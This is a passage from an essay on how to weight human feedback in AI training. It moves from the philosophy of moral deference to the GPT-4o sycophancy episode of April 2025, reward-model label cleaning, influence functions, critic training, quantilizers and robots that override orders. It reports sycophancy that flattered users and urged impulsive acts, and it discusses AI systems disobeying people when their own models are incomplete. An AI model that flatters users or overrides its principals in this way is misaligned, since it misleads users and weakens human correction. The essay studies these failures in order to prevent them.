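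The fourth premise is too strong. Suppose that moral questions have right answers and that Mia gets 60 per cent of yes-or-no moral questions right. She marks two advisers by comparing their answers with hers. If their mistakes are unrelated to hers, an adviser who is right 95 per cent of the time will match her on 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 59 per cent of the questions. One who is right 70 per cent of the time will match her on 54 per cent. With many hundreds of questions, Mia could probably tell which adviser was better, although she is a worse judge than either of them.

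But people's moral mistakes are often related. A friend who had the same upbringing and made all of Mia's mistakes would agree with her on every question, so she would rank the friend first. In the interview, Pierson worries that people with poor moral judgment will tend to pick advisers who share it. Someone with no sense of direction, by contrast, can still see who reaches the destination.

### Records that build up through changes of mind

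McGrath describes one kind of moral track record that people can build without an outside check. If one person has often disagreed with another and, after further thought or experience, has usually come to agree with them, she has some reason to think that the other person is right about their present disagreements too.

The charity could check its own files for this. If the managers once rejected 12 of the clerk's objections and now accept nine of them, they should take her objection to soothing replies more seriously, even though following it lowers the number of presses. They would need to review all 12, since the ones they now accept are easier to remember.

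This is evidence, but people also change their minds for reasons that have little to do with who was right. McGrath suggests that public opinion of same-sex couples changed quickly in the 1990s more because well-liked public figures came out as gay than because of abstract argument. She treats this change as progress, but admiration for public figures can also spread a mistake, and anyone who made that mistake earlier would then seem to have been ahead of their time.

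A track record of value judgments also becomes clear only late. McGrath notes that when otherwise good people take part in a wrongful practice, their participation looks like evidence that the practice is acceptable. She cites Jeremy Bentham on animals and John Stuart Mill on women as ahead of their time. A contemporary who based trust on agreement would have trusted both men less because of these views. McGrath accepts that a good record of this kind counts in favour of utilitarianism, both men's tradition, although she would first want to compare it with the records of rival traditions.

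### Whether the demand for a check is too strong

Sliwa rejects the demand for an independent check. She argues that people don't choose a doctor by grading answers to disputed medical questions, because nobody knows the answers to those either. A person also can't check someone else's eyesight without relying on her own senses, or someone's mathematics without relying on her own reasoning or that of people she trusts. If relying on others required an independent check, people would have to stop believing one another about much more than morality.

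She also argues that a missing check affects a person's own judgment as much as anyone else's. If Mia can't independently verify her adviser's moral views, she can't verify her own either, so the lack of a check is no reason to prefer her own. Likewise, the charity's managers have no better check on their decision to value button presses than on the clerk's objection to it. They can't justify giving the clerk a low weight by saying that nobody can verify her values.

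On Sliwa's account, a person needs only some reason to think the adviser is reliable on the question. A couple planning a wedding may ask a friend whether it would be fair to request more money from the richer parents, because they know their own interest could bias them. Practice can also make someone a better judge, as a doctor learns to read X-rays by seeing many of them. Other good reasons include sensible answers to related questions and a recommendation from someone trustworthy. The clerk has spent years watching frightened people deal with official letters, so the charity has this kind of reason to trust her judgment of whether a reply is condescending.

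The comparisons with sight and mathematics are weaker than they look. People who look at the same table nearly always agree about where it is, and mathematicians usually come to agree about whether a proof works. This agreement is some assurance that their sight and reasoning are reliable. People don't agree in this way about contested moral questions, which was the other half of McGrath's argument.

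Sliwa largely accepts this limit. She says that if art experts dispute whether a painting is by Monet, the owner can't settle the matter by picking one of them, and that someone can't settle whether it is wrong to eat meat by asking a single friend. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* likewise explains the suspicion of moral deference by comparing it to deferring to an equal, which is suspicious on any subject. Sliwa's defence therefore works well for everyday advice, but less well for a dispute about what the assistant is for, where informed people may disagree.

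### Reasons to trust or distrust someone without a record

Even on contested questions, people can have good reasons to distrust a particular judge. As Sherman points out, McGrath conceded that abolitionists could reasonably think themselves better judges of slavery than their opponents, because money from the slave trade distorted the opponents' views. The abolitionists could see this without an independent check on the morality of slavery, as long as they knew that financial interests distort judgment on other subjects, where people can check it.

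Sherman sets three conditions for claiming an advantage of this kind in a moral dispute. Most people who have considered the matter must agree that it is an advantage, the opponents would probably have to admit this too if they thought about it, and there must be a plausible explanation of why they haven't noticed that they lack it. His examples include being willing to consider that one is wrong and knowing about common errors in reasoning. He uses them to defend his own views on same-sex marriage and equality between men and women. But his claim that his opponents are more often dogmatic is partly a guess, and each side in a dispute will be tempted to make the same guess about the other.

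The charity can use this approach with more confidence because it can find out who employs its annotators. The annotator who works for a lender gains if the assistant recommends consolidation loans, and he would probably distrust a rival lender's advice for the same reason. So the charity can discount his judgment without first deciding how to balance comfort against usefulness.

When people are consulted as representatives, their interest in the outcome is a reason to include them rather than to discount them. The valley's residents have a claim to a vote because the dam could flood their homes. A planner who excluded them as biased would be treating them as witnesses to a fact when they are parties to the decision. People in debt also have an interest in how the assistant treats them, which is a good reason to ask them.

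There can also be positive reasons for trust. Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, describes a person facing a difficult decision, such as how much to give to charity. She gathers facts, considers similar cases, looks for her own biases and talks to people she respects. She expects to judge the question better afterwards, or she wouldn't go to the trouble. Moral philosophers do this for a living, with training and critics to help them, so Lohmar concludes that they are more reliable than the average person.

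Preparation probably helps, and it gives the charity a reason to prefer annotators who have thought about a case over those who have glanced at it. But it doesn't identify who is right when well-prepared people disagree. McGrath notes that many philosophy professors meet every standard of preparation and still contradict each other. Lohmar also assumes that ordinary people answer moral questions somewhat better than chance in order to show that philosophers are reliable enough to count as experts. That assumption is least secure where a whole society shares a prejudice. Andow (2015) argues in *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable* that philosophers get enough feedback on the quality of their intuitions. If the feedback comes from colleagues with the same intuitions, it has the same weakness as any check based on agreement.

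### Judging advice by what happens to people

The most direct answer to the credentials problem is to look at what happens to people who take the advice. Suppose neighbours in a close-knit town often bring their troubles to one woman and act on what she tells them. People who know them well see their lives get better or worse while nothing else important changes, and ordinary knowledge of how lives go suggests that the advice caused the change. If the lives of a high proportion of those she advises improve in this way, the best explanation may be that she has moral knowledge, since luck would be unlikely to produce so many good results.

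This works like score-based trust, but people observe a different result. Button presses record how a user felt for a moment, whereas friends who watch someone's life for a year can notice an eviction, a reconciliation or a return to work, whether or not anyone had thought to measure it.

It is hard to tell whether the advice caused the change. A person who follows hard advice may be more determined than one who doesn't, and jobs and illnesses also change lives. A single adviser may also have too few cases to go on. If 14 of 20 people who received blunt replies kept their homes, compared with 9 of 20 who received soothing ones, the gap could easily be luck. If the figures were 140 of 200 and 90 of 200, luck would be very unlikely to produce the gap. The charity could therefore judge the advice better than the neighbours could if it assigned the two kinds of reply at random and followed up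 enough users.

Moral advice can also be right even if it leaves the person who takes it worse off. An employee who reports a fraud may lose her job. Wrong advice can benefit the person who takes it, as when someone escapes a debt by leaving his sister, who guaranteed the loan, to pay it. An observer who looked only at him would credit whoever suggested it. A fair check of the advice would have to include the sister, which means deciding whose lives count and how to weigh them against each other.

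This does bring some moral judgment back in, but the observer needs only enough to recognise that it is bad to be evicted, to live in fear or to lose touch with one's children. Most people can do that without knowing what advice would have prevented it, just as they can tell that a shoe pinches without knowing how to make one. The adviser is still needed, so the fourth premise of the credentials problem fails in these cases.

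The reply works only where elementary judgments are enough to interpret the result. Suppose blunt replies gave users three terrible months but saved more homes, while soothing replies gave them calm months but led to more evictions. If the clerk and the managers agree that keeping a home matters more, a follow-up survey can settle their dispute independently, because neither side's view of the button affects the answer. If they disagree about how much fear is worth causing to save one more home, the survey can't settle it, because any way the charity counted "better lives" would already favour one side.

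The check could also turn into another fixed score. Suppose the charity adopts the share of users who keep their homes as its measure and weights annotators by whether their feedback raises it. An annotator who objects that the assistant is ruining guarantors would then be given less weight, as the clerk was when the score was button presses. The share of users who keep their homes is a much better measure than button presses, but the weighting would be circular in the same way.

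### Which judgments can earn weight

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing the role that suits each one. This matters for track records because a single opinion often contains several claims. McGrath distinguishes pure moral deference from cases where the other person simply knows more facts. A student who accepts a historian's view of which Nazi was the worst relies mostly on the historian's knowledge of what each of them did. The clerk's objection to soothing also rests partly on a factual claim. She thinks soothing is harmful because she believes that people who feel soothed leave letters unopened, and the charity can check whether they do.

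Three kinds of judgment can therefore earn weight from a track record: factual claims, predictions of what a community will think, and advice about how to reach a result that everyone involved accepts as good. The last kind includes moral advice whose effects people can recognise with elementary judgment. A source who keeps getting any of these wrong should count for less.

If people agree on the facts and still disagree about how much fear is worth causing, no track record can show whose answer should count for more. The decision then belongs to people with a claim to make it, and the charity could ask a representative panel of its users. It should weight members according to whom they represent, and set those weights before seeing their answers. It could discard random clicks, which express nobody's view, but it shouldn't remove a member for disagreeing with the rest. Coyne suggests majority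 rule as a starting point, especially when the same people vote on many issues and those who lose one vote can win another. A group that always loses would need further protection.

Splitting the questions means the charity must then combine the answers. It might have reliable findings about deadlines, a style its managers prefer and a panel's verdict on comfort, and one reply may not satisfy all three. Coyne admits that his proposal doesn't say how to weigh them, and suggests asking which of the three roles should govern that decision too.

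The clerk would have no vote on such a panel because she isn't one of the charity's users. She could still tell the panel what she has seen happen to people who left the court's letter unopened, and its members could use her track record on such facts to decide how far to believe her.

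## Judging human feedback by model scores in language-model training

Developers of language models often judge human feedback by a score that itself comes from earlier feedback. The score may be the share of users who press thumbs-up, or a rating from a reward model or another language model. A good objection can count as a mistake under such a score, so it helps to find out whose preferences each score reflects.

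### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its replies were aimed too much at pleasing users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

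OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, so the result depends on how much weight each one gets. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so the ratings probably made the problem worse. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which is also the weakness of the debt charity's button.

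Before the launch, the new version generally did well in tests on fixed sets of questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely on measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model, so this one was unlikely to reveal that users were giving a thumbs-up to the wrong things.

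Experienced staff also spend time talking to each new model, partly to catch what the other tests miss. Some of them said this one felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions, even though the measurements were good. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

This is close to the circular reasoning in the charity's case, because OpenAI overruled its testers using the measurements they were there to check. However, people made that decision after considering the testers' doubts, and could have decided otherwise. No algorithm had reduced the weight given to the testers' feedback. The testers also did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. The court clerk's complaint is much easier to act on, because she can say which replies do harm and why.

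One episode can't show how often such impressions are right, and OpenAI doesn't report how many earlier updates felt slightly off to someone but turned out fine. The episode also isn't a reason to ignore users, since user feedback was among the signals OpenAI monitored in the two days after the launch, when it realised something was wrong.

OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches when "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" point to problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy. The first commitment matters more for faults nobody has named yet, because a sycophancy test can catch only sycophancy. If OpenAI keeps that commitment, a tester's objection can stop a launch without anyone first showing that acting on it improves the numbers she distrusts.

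### How much damage unreliable feedback does

Developers can't defer to every objection, because bad feedback also does harm. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, studied this harm by training models on feedback they knew to be poor. In most of their experiments, small language models that often made mistakes stood in for unreliable people and supervised larger models. The tasks were solving school mathematics problems, writing database queries and following instructions safely.

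Training had two stages. In the first, the larger model learned to imitate example answers, many of them wrong. It became more accurate than the examples but remained much less accurate than the same model trained on correct answers. In the second, it learned from comparisons between pairs of its own answers, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains on chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

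The comparisons should have corrected the mistakes the larger model had picked up from the examples. On the mathematics problems, comparisons made by an evaluator with access to the right answers did help. When the small model made the comparisons, DPO improved the larger model little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse. Ye and colleagues trace this to the penalty for moving too far from the starting model. When the penalty was weak, the larger model learned the errors in the comparisons, and when it was strong, the model couldn't change enough to unlearn the errors from the first stage.

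Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to repair the examples:

1. Train a model on the original example answers.
2. Have the model write an alternative to each example.
3. Ask the unreliable evaluator which of the two is better, and replace the original if the alternative wins.
4. Train a new model on the revised examples, and repeat.

This improved on DPO in all four simulated tests. It also did better with a 70-billion-parameter model when the examples and comparisons came from human workers under time pressure. The differences were modest. On the mathematics test with the smaller models, accuracy stayed between about 35 and 39 per cent in every round for every method.

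The study is good evidence that poor comparisons can waste a stage of training or make a model worse. In mathematics and database queries, "poor" has a clear meaning because the researchers could check the answers. For instruction-following, GPT-4o acted as a judge and compared the models' replies with reference answers, so the standard was partly another model's judgment. The method does not weight people by reliability, so it also shows that developers can sometimes reduce the harm from bad feedback without deciding whom to trust.

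### Reward models that overrule human labels

Developers can use reward models to look for bad labels. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, did this with Anthropic-HH, a widely used set of comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant. They compared each human label with the rankings of eight reward models. Of the labels, 37 per cent matched all eight rankings, 7 per cent matched none, and more than a quarter matched fewer than half.

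Three people then re-examined 160 of the comparisons. They agreed more often with labels that more of the reward models had supported. Some of the labels that the committee had unanimously rejected were plainly wrong. In one case, someone had asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the original annotator had preferred a reply that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys.

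When the whole committee and most of the new annotators opposed the original label, Yeh and colleagues attributed 64 per cent of the cases to simple mistakes. When the three new annotators disagreed among themselves, mistakes explained only 2 per cent of the cases, while 94 per cent came from subjective questions, different criteria or different ideas of how bad a fault was. A unanimous committee therefore seems useful for detecting mistakes, but annotators usually disagree with each other for other reasons.

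The cleaning method partly accounts for this difference. It reverses a label when all eight reward models score the other reply higher. From the harmlessness data, it removes pairs whose labels match the scores of only one to three models, because both replies in such pairs were often bad. It keeps everything else. The researchers trained one model on the cleaned data and another on the original data, and the first won or tied 77 per cent of 100 comparisons. With three other training methods, the figure was 71 to 73 per cent. Because these figures include ties, they overstate how often the cleaned data gave a better reply.

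The researchers had chosen the committee's eight reward models for their high scores on RewardBench, a benchmark of whether reward models pick the better of two replies. The models scored between 77 and 89 per cent overall, but between 51 and 77 per cent on difficult chat comparisons, where guessing would get about 50.

By Yeh and colleagues' own descriptions, at least five of their eight outside reward models had trained partly on Anthropic-HH. This weakens their argument that outside models are less likely to have absorbed a dataset's errors than models trained on it. At least six had trained on UltraFeedback, a collection of preferences based on GPT-4's ratings. GPT-4o then judged which of the two finished models gave better replies. The reward models could therefore overrule a human label partly because it differed from GPT-4's preferences, and GPT-4o, a related model, would then judge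 whether the change had helped. The cleaning may still have worked, but the 77 per cent is weak evidence that people would prefer the result.

A ninth reward model also scored the replies. The average score it gave rose from 5.30 with the original data to 7.32 with the cleaned data. But a cruder method, which reversed every label that fewer than half the committee supported, scored 7.40. That method treats all those labels as mistakes, although human reviewers had found that many such disagreements were about taste or standards. The ninth model's scores may therefore partly reflect agreement with other reward models. The researchers had people study the labels but not compare the trained models.

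If all eight reward models preferred soothing replies, this method would turn each of the clerk's votes for a blunt reply into a vote for a soothing one. Yeh and colleagues also suggest a safer use of the committee, asking annotators to recheck any label that every reward model rejects. The clerk could then explain her choice, and an annotator who had clicked the wrong reply could correct the label.

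Later work has moved away from treating an outside model's judgment as a fixed measure of quality. Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization, for instance, estimates reliability from agreement among the annotators. Other methods test how each label affects the model in training.

### Selecting labels by their influence

These methods ask whether learning from a label would help a model predict a separate set of comparisons, called the validation set. Retraining the model without each label in turn would take far too long, so researchers use an approximation called an influence function. In its simplest form,

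influence ≈ a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + …

Each b is the change that learning the label would make to one of the model's internal numbers. Each a is the change to the same number that would most improve the model's performance on the validation set. A positive total means that learning the label moves the model toward better performance on that set.

Suppose a model has only two such numbers, and changing them by 2 and 1 would make it fit the validation set better. The clerk's label would change them by −1 and −1, so its influence is 2 × (−1) + 1 × (−1), or −3. The lender's employee chooses the other reply. If the model doesn't yet prefer either reply, his label has exactly the opposite effect, and its influence is +3. If the validation set were one that opposite changes would fit better, the clerk's label would have an influence of +3 and the employee's −3. This is score-based trust applied to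 single labels, and whoever chooses the validation set determines the score.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied a fuller version of this calculation to reward models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, used the simple version to choose training data for chat models. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) applied the idea to human preferences between summaries. Their standards came from different places:

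| Method | Validation set | Source of the standard | Check outside that standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues, real labels | 2,629 pairs in which the preferred reply was helpful and short | Crowdworkers' choices, selected by the researchers | People reviewed 200 labels |
| Min and colleagues, simulated annotators | 432 pairs | A scoring formula that had worked well on RewardBench | None by people |
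| Zhang and colleagues | A fifth of UltraFeedback | GPT-4's ratings | Language models judged the replies |
| *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* | 100 pairs of summaries | Crowdworkers' choices | More choices from the same dataset |

*ProDS* (2025), a related method for selecting training examples, also builds its validation pairs from GPT-4's scores.

The review by Min and colleagues is the most useful check because people examined real labels that the method had flagged. Of the 100 labels that seemed most harmful, the reviewers judged 47 wrong, 38 right and 15 ties. In a random sample of 100, they judged only 13 wrong. The method is therefore good at finding labels worth rechecking, but a developer who automatically reversed all 100 flagged labels would correct 47 and make 38 correct ones wrong.

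In another test, Min and colleagues planted labels that favoured long or flattering replies. The method ranked a random planted label as more harmful than a random ordinary one about 80 per cent of the time for length and 71 per cent for flattery. The validation set for flattery contained only 171 pairs, and as few as 50 could be enough to detect planted labels. A developer who suspects sycophancy could therefore check thousands of labels with a small validation set. This wouldn't have helped OpenAI before the launch, though, unless someone had thought to build a validation set without flattery.

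The simulated test assumes that one set of priorities is correct. An "expert", Alice, scores replies by a formula that rewards correctness, coherence and complexity and penalises length. A "non-expert", Bob, weights the same four qualities differently. The method uses Alice's choices to adjust Bob's formula, and his agreement with her rises by 15.8 per cent. This is useful training if Bob is trying to apply Alice's standard. But if he prefers longer replies because his users need full explanations, the method removes a reasonable disagreement about what replies should achieve.

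Zhang and colleagues found that labels with middling influence were better to train on than those with the highest. They divided 5,000 comparisons into thirds by influence. Training on the lowest third made the model worse at predicting other comparisons, while training on the middle third improved it steadily. The highest third made it very confident about a few comparisons at the expense of many others. Their explanation is that the validation set is an imperfect guide to what people prefer, so the labels that fit it best can mislead. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and avoiding the labels with the highest influence is a sensible precaution.

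The final method uses two estimates of influence that take less computation and keeps only labels in the middle range of both. It used 50 to 64 per cent of the data and raised win rates by an average of 13.58 points compared with using all of it. Filtering by GPT-4's scores or by an outside reward model usually helped less. In one case, the GPT-4 filter lowered a model's win rate from 62 to 52 per cent. Both the standard and the judges were language models, so the results show that the method selects data well by those models' standards.

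They also found that a comparison which helps one model can harm another. This complicates using influence scores to weight annotators by reliability. An annotator's weight could fall because a company switched models, even if she was judging as carefully as before.

### Critics rewarded for better revisions

Researchers also judge written criticism by whether it raises scores. One language model, the critic, comments on a draft. A second, the actor, revises the draft, and the critic earns a reward if the revision scores higher. This method doesn't discount any person's feedback, but the rule would work the same way on comments from people.

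In mathematics, the score comes from an answer key, so a critic can't earn a reward by appealing to the judge's taste. The reward can still teach it the wrong habits. *Critique-RL* (2025) trained critics on school mathematics problems and rewarded them based only on the actor's answers. Depending on the details of the reward, the critics either discouraged changes too strongly or pushed so hard for changes that the actor abandoned correct answers.

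*ReCrit* (2026) explains part of the difficulty with science questions. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the actor gets the same reward for keeping a right answer as for correcting a wrong one, and the same reward for keeping a wrong answer as for giving up a right one under criticism. *ReCrit* therefore rewards each kind of change separately, which is possible because the researchers can check the answers from before and after the criticism.

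Influence methods also have a firmer standard on tasks with checkable answers. For models trained on such tasks, *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) selects training problems by their influence on a validation set. The choice of validation problems still determines which skills count, but not which answers are right.

Some labelled tasks have less clear-cut answers. *ProCrit* (2026) trains a critic to help detect sarcasm in posts that combine pictures and text. It rewards the critic for scoring correct drafts high and incorrect ones low, and for comments that improve the actor's revision. The score depends on each post's label, but whether a post is sarcastic is often a matter of interpretation. If a sarcastic post were mislabelled as sincere, the critic would lose reward for pointing out the sarcasm.

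For open-ended writing, the score usually comes from another language model. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, had the actor make five revisions after each critique. A judge model, Qwen-2.5-72B, compared each revision with the draft twice, with the order reversed the second time. The critic's reward was

(number of wins + ½ × number of ties) / 10

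If the judge preferred the revision six times, called two ties and preferred the draft twice, the reward was 0.7.

Yu and colleagues also checked the results with people, on 200 drafts. They compared their critic with one trained on the judge's opinion of the critiques themselves. People preferred the revisions that followed from their critic's comments in 47.5 per cent of cases and the other critic's in 27 per cent. The advantage varied greatly by task:

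| Task | Preferred revisions from the score-rewarded critic | Preferred revisions from the other critic |
|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 67.5% | 15% |
| Mathematics | 57.5% | 20% |
| Question answering | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| Summaries | 30% | 20% |
| Dialogue | 35% | 42.5% |

Each task had only 40 drafts, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the clearest gains were in mathematics and code, where a judge is most likely to know when a revision is better. In dialogue, the task closest to the charity's, the score-rewarded critic did slightly worse.

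A higher score after a critique also doesn't show that the critique caused the improvement. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a writing benchmark. When the actor revised its drafts without a critique, its average score rose by 0.97 points. With critiques from a critic trained on score gains, it rose by 2.11 points, so nearly half of that gain might have happened anyway. With critiques meant for other drafts, it rose by 0.55 points.

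The result also depends on which model follows the advice. In the same study, larger critics wrote better critiques, but the actor's revisions hardly improved. Larger actors gained more from the same critiques. A good adviser can therefore get a low score because the learner can't carry out her advice. If the charity's assistant became rude whenever it tried to be blunt, the clerk's advice would lead to poor replies, even by a measure she accepted.

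Kim and colleagues instead have a judge read the draft, the critique and the revision together. The judge considers whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the actor followed the critique, and whether the revision reduced that weakness. This method is a fairer test of specific advice, and a critic trained with it raised the score by 2.78 points. If the clerk said that a reply hid the court deadline, the judge would check whether the revision made the deadline clear, but would first have to agree that hiding it was a weakness.

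The judge in the main experiments was the language model gpt-oss-120B. A second language model chose the same best critique for 89.5 per cent of prompts, so the result doesn't depend on one model's quirks, though the two could share a bias. Three university students also compared replies to 50 writing prompts without knowing which system had written them. By majority vote, they preferred the actor trained with the new critic to the original actor on 42 prompts, and the original on three. They didn't compare it with an actor trained with the score-gain critic, so the evidence that the new reward is better than the score-gain reward comes from model judges. The two trained actors' scores on the writing benchmark were close, at 75.96 and 75.63 points.

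All these critics can suggest ways to improve a score, but their training does little to reward questioning it. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) makes this restriction explicit by instructing its critic to base its suggestions strictly on "the official scoring information". That is sensible when the score defines the task. If the charity gave a critic the same instructions and a count of button presses, the critic could recommend a warmer opening sentence, but it could not suggest checking whether people had opened their letters.

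## Methods that let feedback correct the standard

The debt charity needs a way for the clerk's objection to change how it measures the assistant. But it can't let every objection do so, because she may be wrong and the lender's employee can object too. Researchers have worked on parts of this problem, some in theory and some with robots.

### When neither the feedback nor the score is final

Abram Demski's *Learning Normativity* (2020) describes the problem in its most general form. Training usually reduces a *loss function*, which is like a task score except that lower is better. Demski argues that nobody can write a perfect loss function for what people want, and that no kind of feedback is reliable enough to replace it. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, he adds that designers usually intend a loss function as a rough guide to what is good, but the system treats it as exact.

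His main example is language. Children hear many mistakes, adults correct them imperfectly, and linguists can't state all the rules, yet nearly everyone learns to speak. Jérémy, who reviewed the essay in 2021 with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, objects that language has no single correct usage to learn, since journalism and fiction follow different norms. The charity may likewise have no single right balance between comfort and usefulness.

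Demski wants people to be able to give *uncertain feedback*. One way is for the person to state a probability that the system then adopts, whatever it believed before. For example, the clerk might say that the blunt reply has an 80 per cent chance of being better. Demski prefers virtual evidence, where the clerk states only how strongly her judgment should count. If it counts four to one in favour of the blunt reply, a system that gave that reply a 50 per cent chance of being better moves to 80 per cent, and one that gave it 20 per cent moves to 50. Somebody still has to choose the four-to-one figure, which serves the same purpose as a reliability weight.

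He also wants *reinterpretable feedback*, meaning that the system can revise its interpretation of past feedback. When people call something "weird", they may mean that it is unusual or bad. A system might also learn that someone's ratings are worse just before lunch. In the charity's case, the clerk may mark a soothing reply "inaccurate" because it leaves out the deadline, even though every sentence in it is true. A system that takes the label literally will count this as an error, but one that can reinterpret it might learn what she is objecting to.

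But the system needs some standard for choosing between interpretations. "She means that the deadline is missing" and "she marks warm replies down when she is tired" might both fit her labels. If designers write a rule for choosing, that rule can be wrong in the same way as the original loss function. If the system learns the rule from feedback, it needs a further standard for judging how well it has learned the rule. Demski thinks each added level of learning gains something, but every level leaves a new standard to specify.

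### Recursive quantilizers

Demski responds by making every level learnable and having one system learn them all, so that a lesson at one level helps at the others. His proposal uses a *quantilizer*, which deliberately limits how far it optimises. It takes a collection of options that are unlikely to be disastrous, ranks them by a score, and picks at random from the top fraction q. For example, the charity could take 1,000 replies that a careful adviser might have written and send one at random from the 100 with the most predicted button presses. If at most one reply in 1,000 would be disastrous, the chance of sending one is at most 0.001 / 0.1, or 1 per cent.

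In his first version, the system fixed the meaning of each piece of feedback when it arrived, which Demski counted as a serious failing. The revised version, in *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020), selects whole question-answering systems, and works like this:

1. People supply a collection of fairly safe candidate systems and a simple way to score them, which takes all human feedback literally.
2. A quantilizer picks at random from the candidates with high scores.
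3. The procedure takes two of the selected systems. It asks one how to score the next candidates and the other which candidates are safe to choose from, then quantilizes again.
4. It repeats step 3 until another round makes no difference.

This is meant to leave the system free to reinterpret what people say but unable to ignore them altogether. Literal feedback always shapes the first round, so the clerk's objection has some effect on every later round. In those rounds, the system can work out that by "inaccurate" she meant "leaves out the deadline".

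Demski himself doubts that quantilizers are the right tool. The guarantee about disasters weakens each time the procedure repeats. If every round can multiply the risk by ten, a limit of 0.1 per cent rises to 1 per cent, then 10, then 100. The procedure could still be safe if it got much better at recognising disasters each round, but he has no proof that it would. A bad scoring rule in one round can also lead the procedure to select a worse one for the next.

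Others doubted that the higher levels would work. One commenter argued that people often overlook in the abstract what would be obvious to them in a concrete case. The clerk can say which reply is better, and probably what she meant by "inaccurate", but she may have nothing useful to say about how a system should compare theories of what annotators mean. Demski agreed that this was a significant barrier, but answered that the system only has to accept feedback at every level, and that what it learns at one level should carry over to others. Carrying over is plausible for general advice such as "allow for uncertainty", but nobody has shown that it works for advice on interpreting people.

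The same commenter worried that early feedback could determine how the system read everything later, including attempts to correct it. Demski proposed restarting training whenever new feedback arrives, so that all of it enters the first round together. He accepted that this would be impractical, and the two never settled whether it would solve the problem. Jérémy also questions the ways of ending the regress. A learner that judges its own methods depends heavily on its starting assumptions, and two such learners might reach different conclusions about the same feedback.

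The charity can stop after two or three levels if identifiable people take responsibility for the top one and will reconsider it when they hear a good objection. For AI systems, the commenter similarly favoured using an interpretation that is good enough for now, watching for failures and repairing it. Demski expects any fixed interpretation to fail when a much more capable system relies on it. This is a serious worry for such systems but a smaller one for an assistant that answers questions about debt.

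### Robots that treat orders as evidence

A simpler method drops the higher levels and treats what people say as imperfect evidence of what they want. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order at each step and chooses whether to follow it. An action's value is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the person cares about it. Only the person knows these weights. She usually orders good actions but sometimes makes mistakes. The robot infers the weights from all her orders so far and takes the action that best fits those weights.

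Suppose a machine makes a morning drink for a woman who always prefers the same drink, either coffee or tea, but orders the other one on a fifth of mornings. An obedient machine is right 80 per cent of the time. By the third morning, a machine that makes whichever drink she has ordered more often is right about 90 per cent of the time. Milli and colleagues prove that the best machine of this second kind never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that it does better, by sometimes disobeying, unless the person makes no mistakes.

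The proof assumes that the robot's model of her preferences includes everything she cares about. Suppose she wants coffee on 70 per cent of mornings and tea on the rest, when she has slept badly, but the robot's model can't represent sleep. The robot ends up always choosing coffee and is right 70 per cent of the time, while obeying her would be right 80 per cent of the time. It treats her orders for tea as mistakes, just as a method with a fixed score would treat the clerk's objections.

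In simulations with ten possible actions, robots that lacked some relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more and still did better than the always-obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

They also found a way for the robot to notice that something is missing, provided it adopts whichever preferences make the orders so far most probable. After only one order, such a robot should follow it if any preferences the robot can represent would make that order the best choice. Suppose the assistant describes replies only by warmth and length, and the clerk must choose from three: one warm and long, one average on both, and one cold and short. She picks the average one. No preference about warmth and length makes that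 reply better than both the others, so either she made a mistake or she cares about something else, such as the deadline.

The robot in the simulation obeyed the first ten orders and checked how many it would have followed if each had been the only one. If there were too few, it kept obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were. The charity can't copy this method directly, because it can't obey both the clerk and the lender's employee when they give opposite orders. Obeying also doesn't add the missing feature to the model.

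### Asking what is missing

A low β, the reliability number in the preference formula, is usually taken as a sign that the source of the feedback is unreliable. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) treat it instead as a sign that the robot's model may be wrong. In their example, a person pushes a robot arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but the robot's list of things people might care about doesn't include distance from the table. Nothing on the list explains the push well, so the robot's estimate of β is low.

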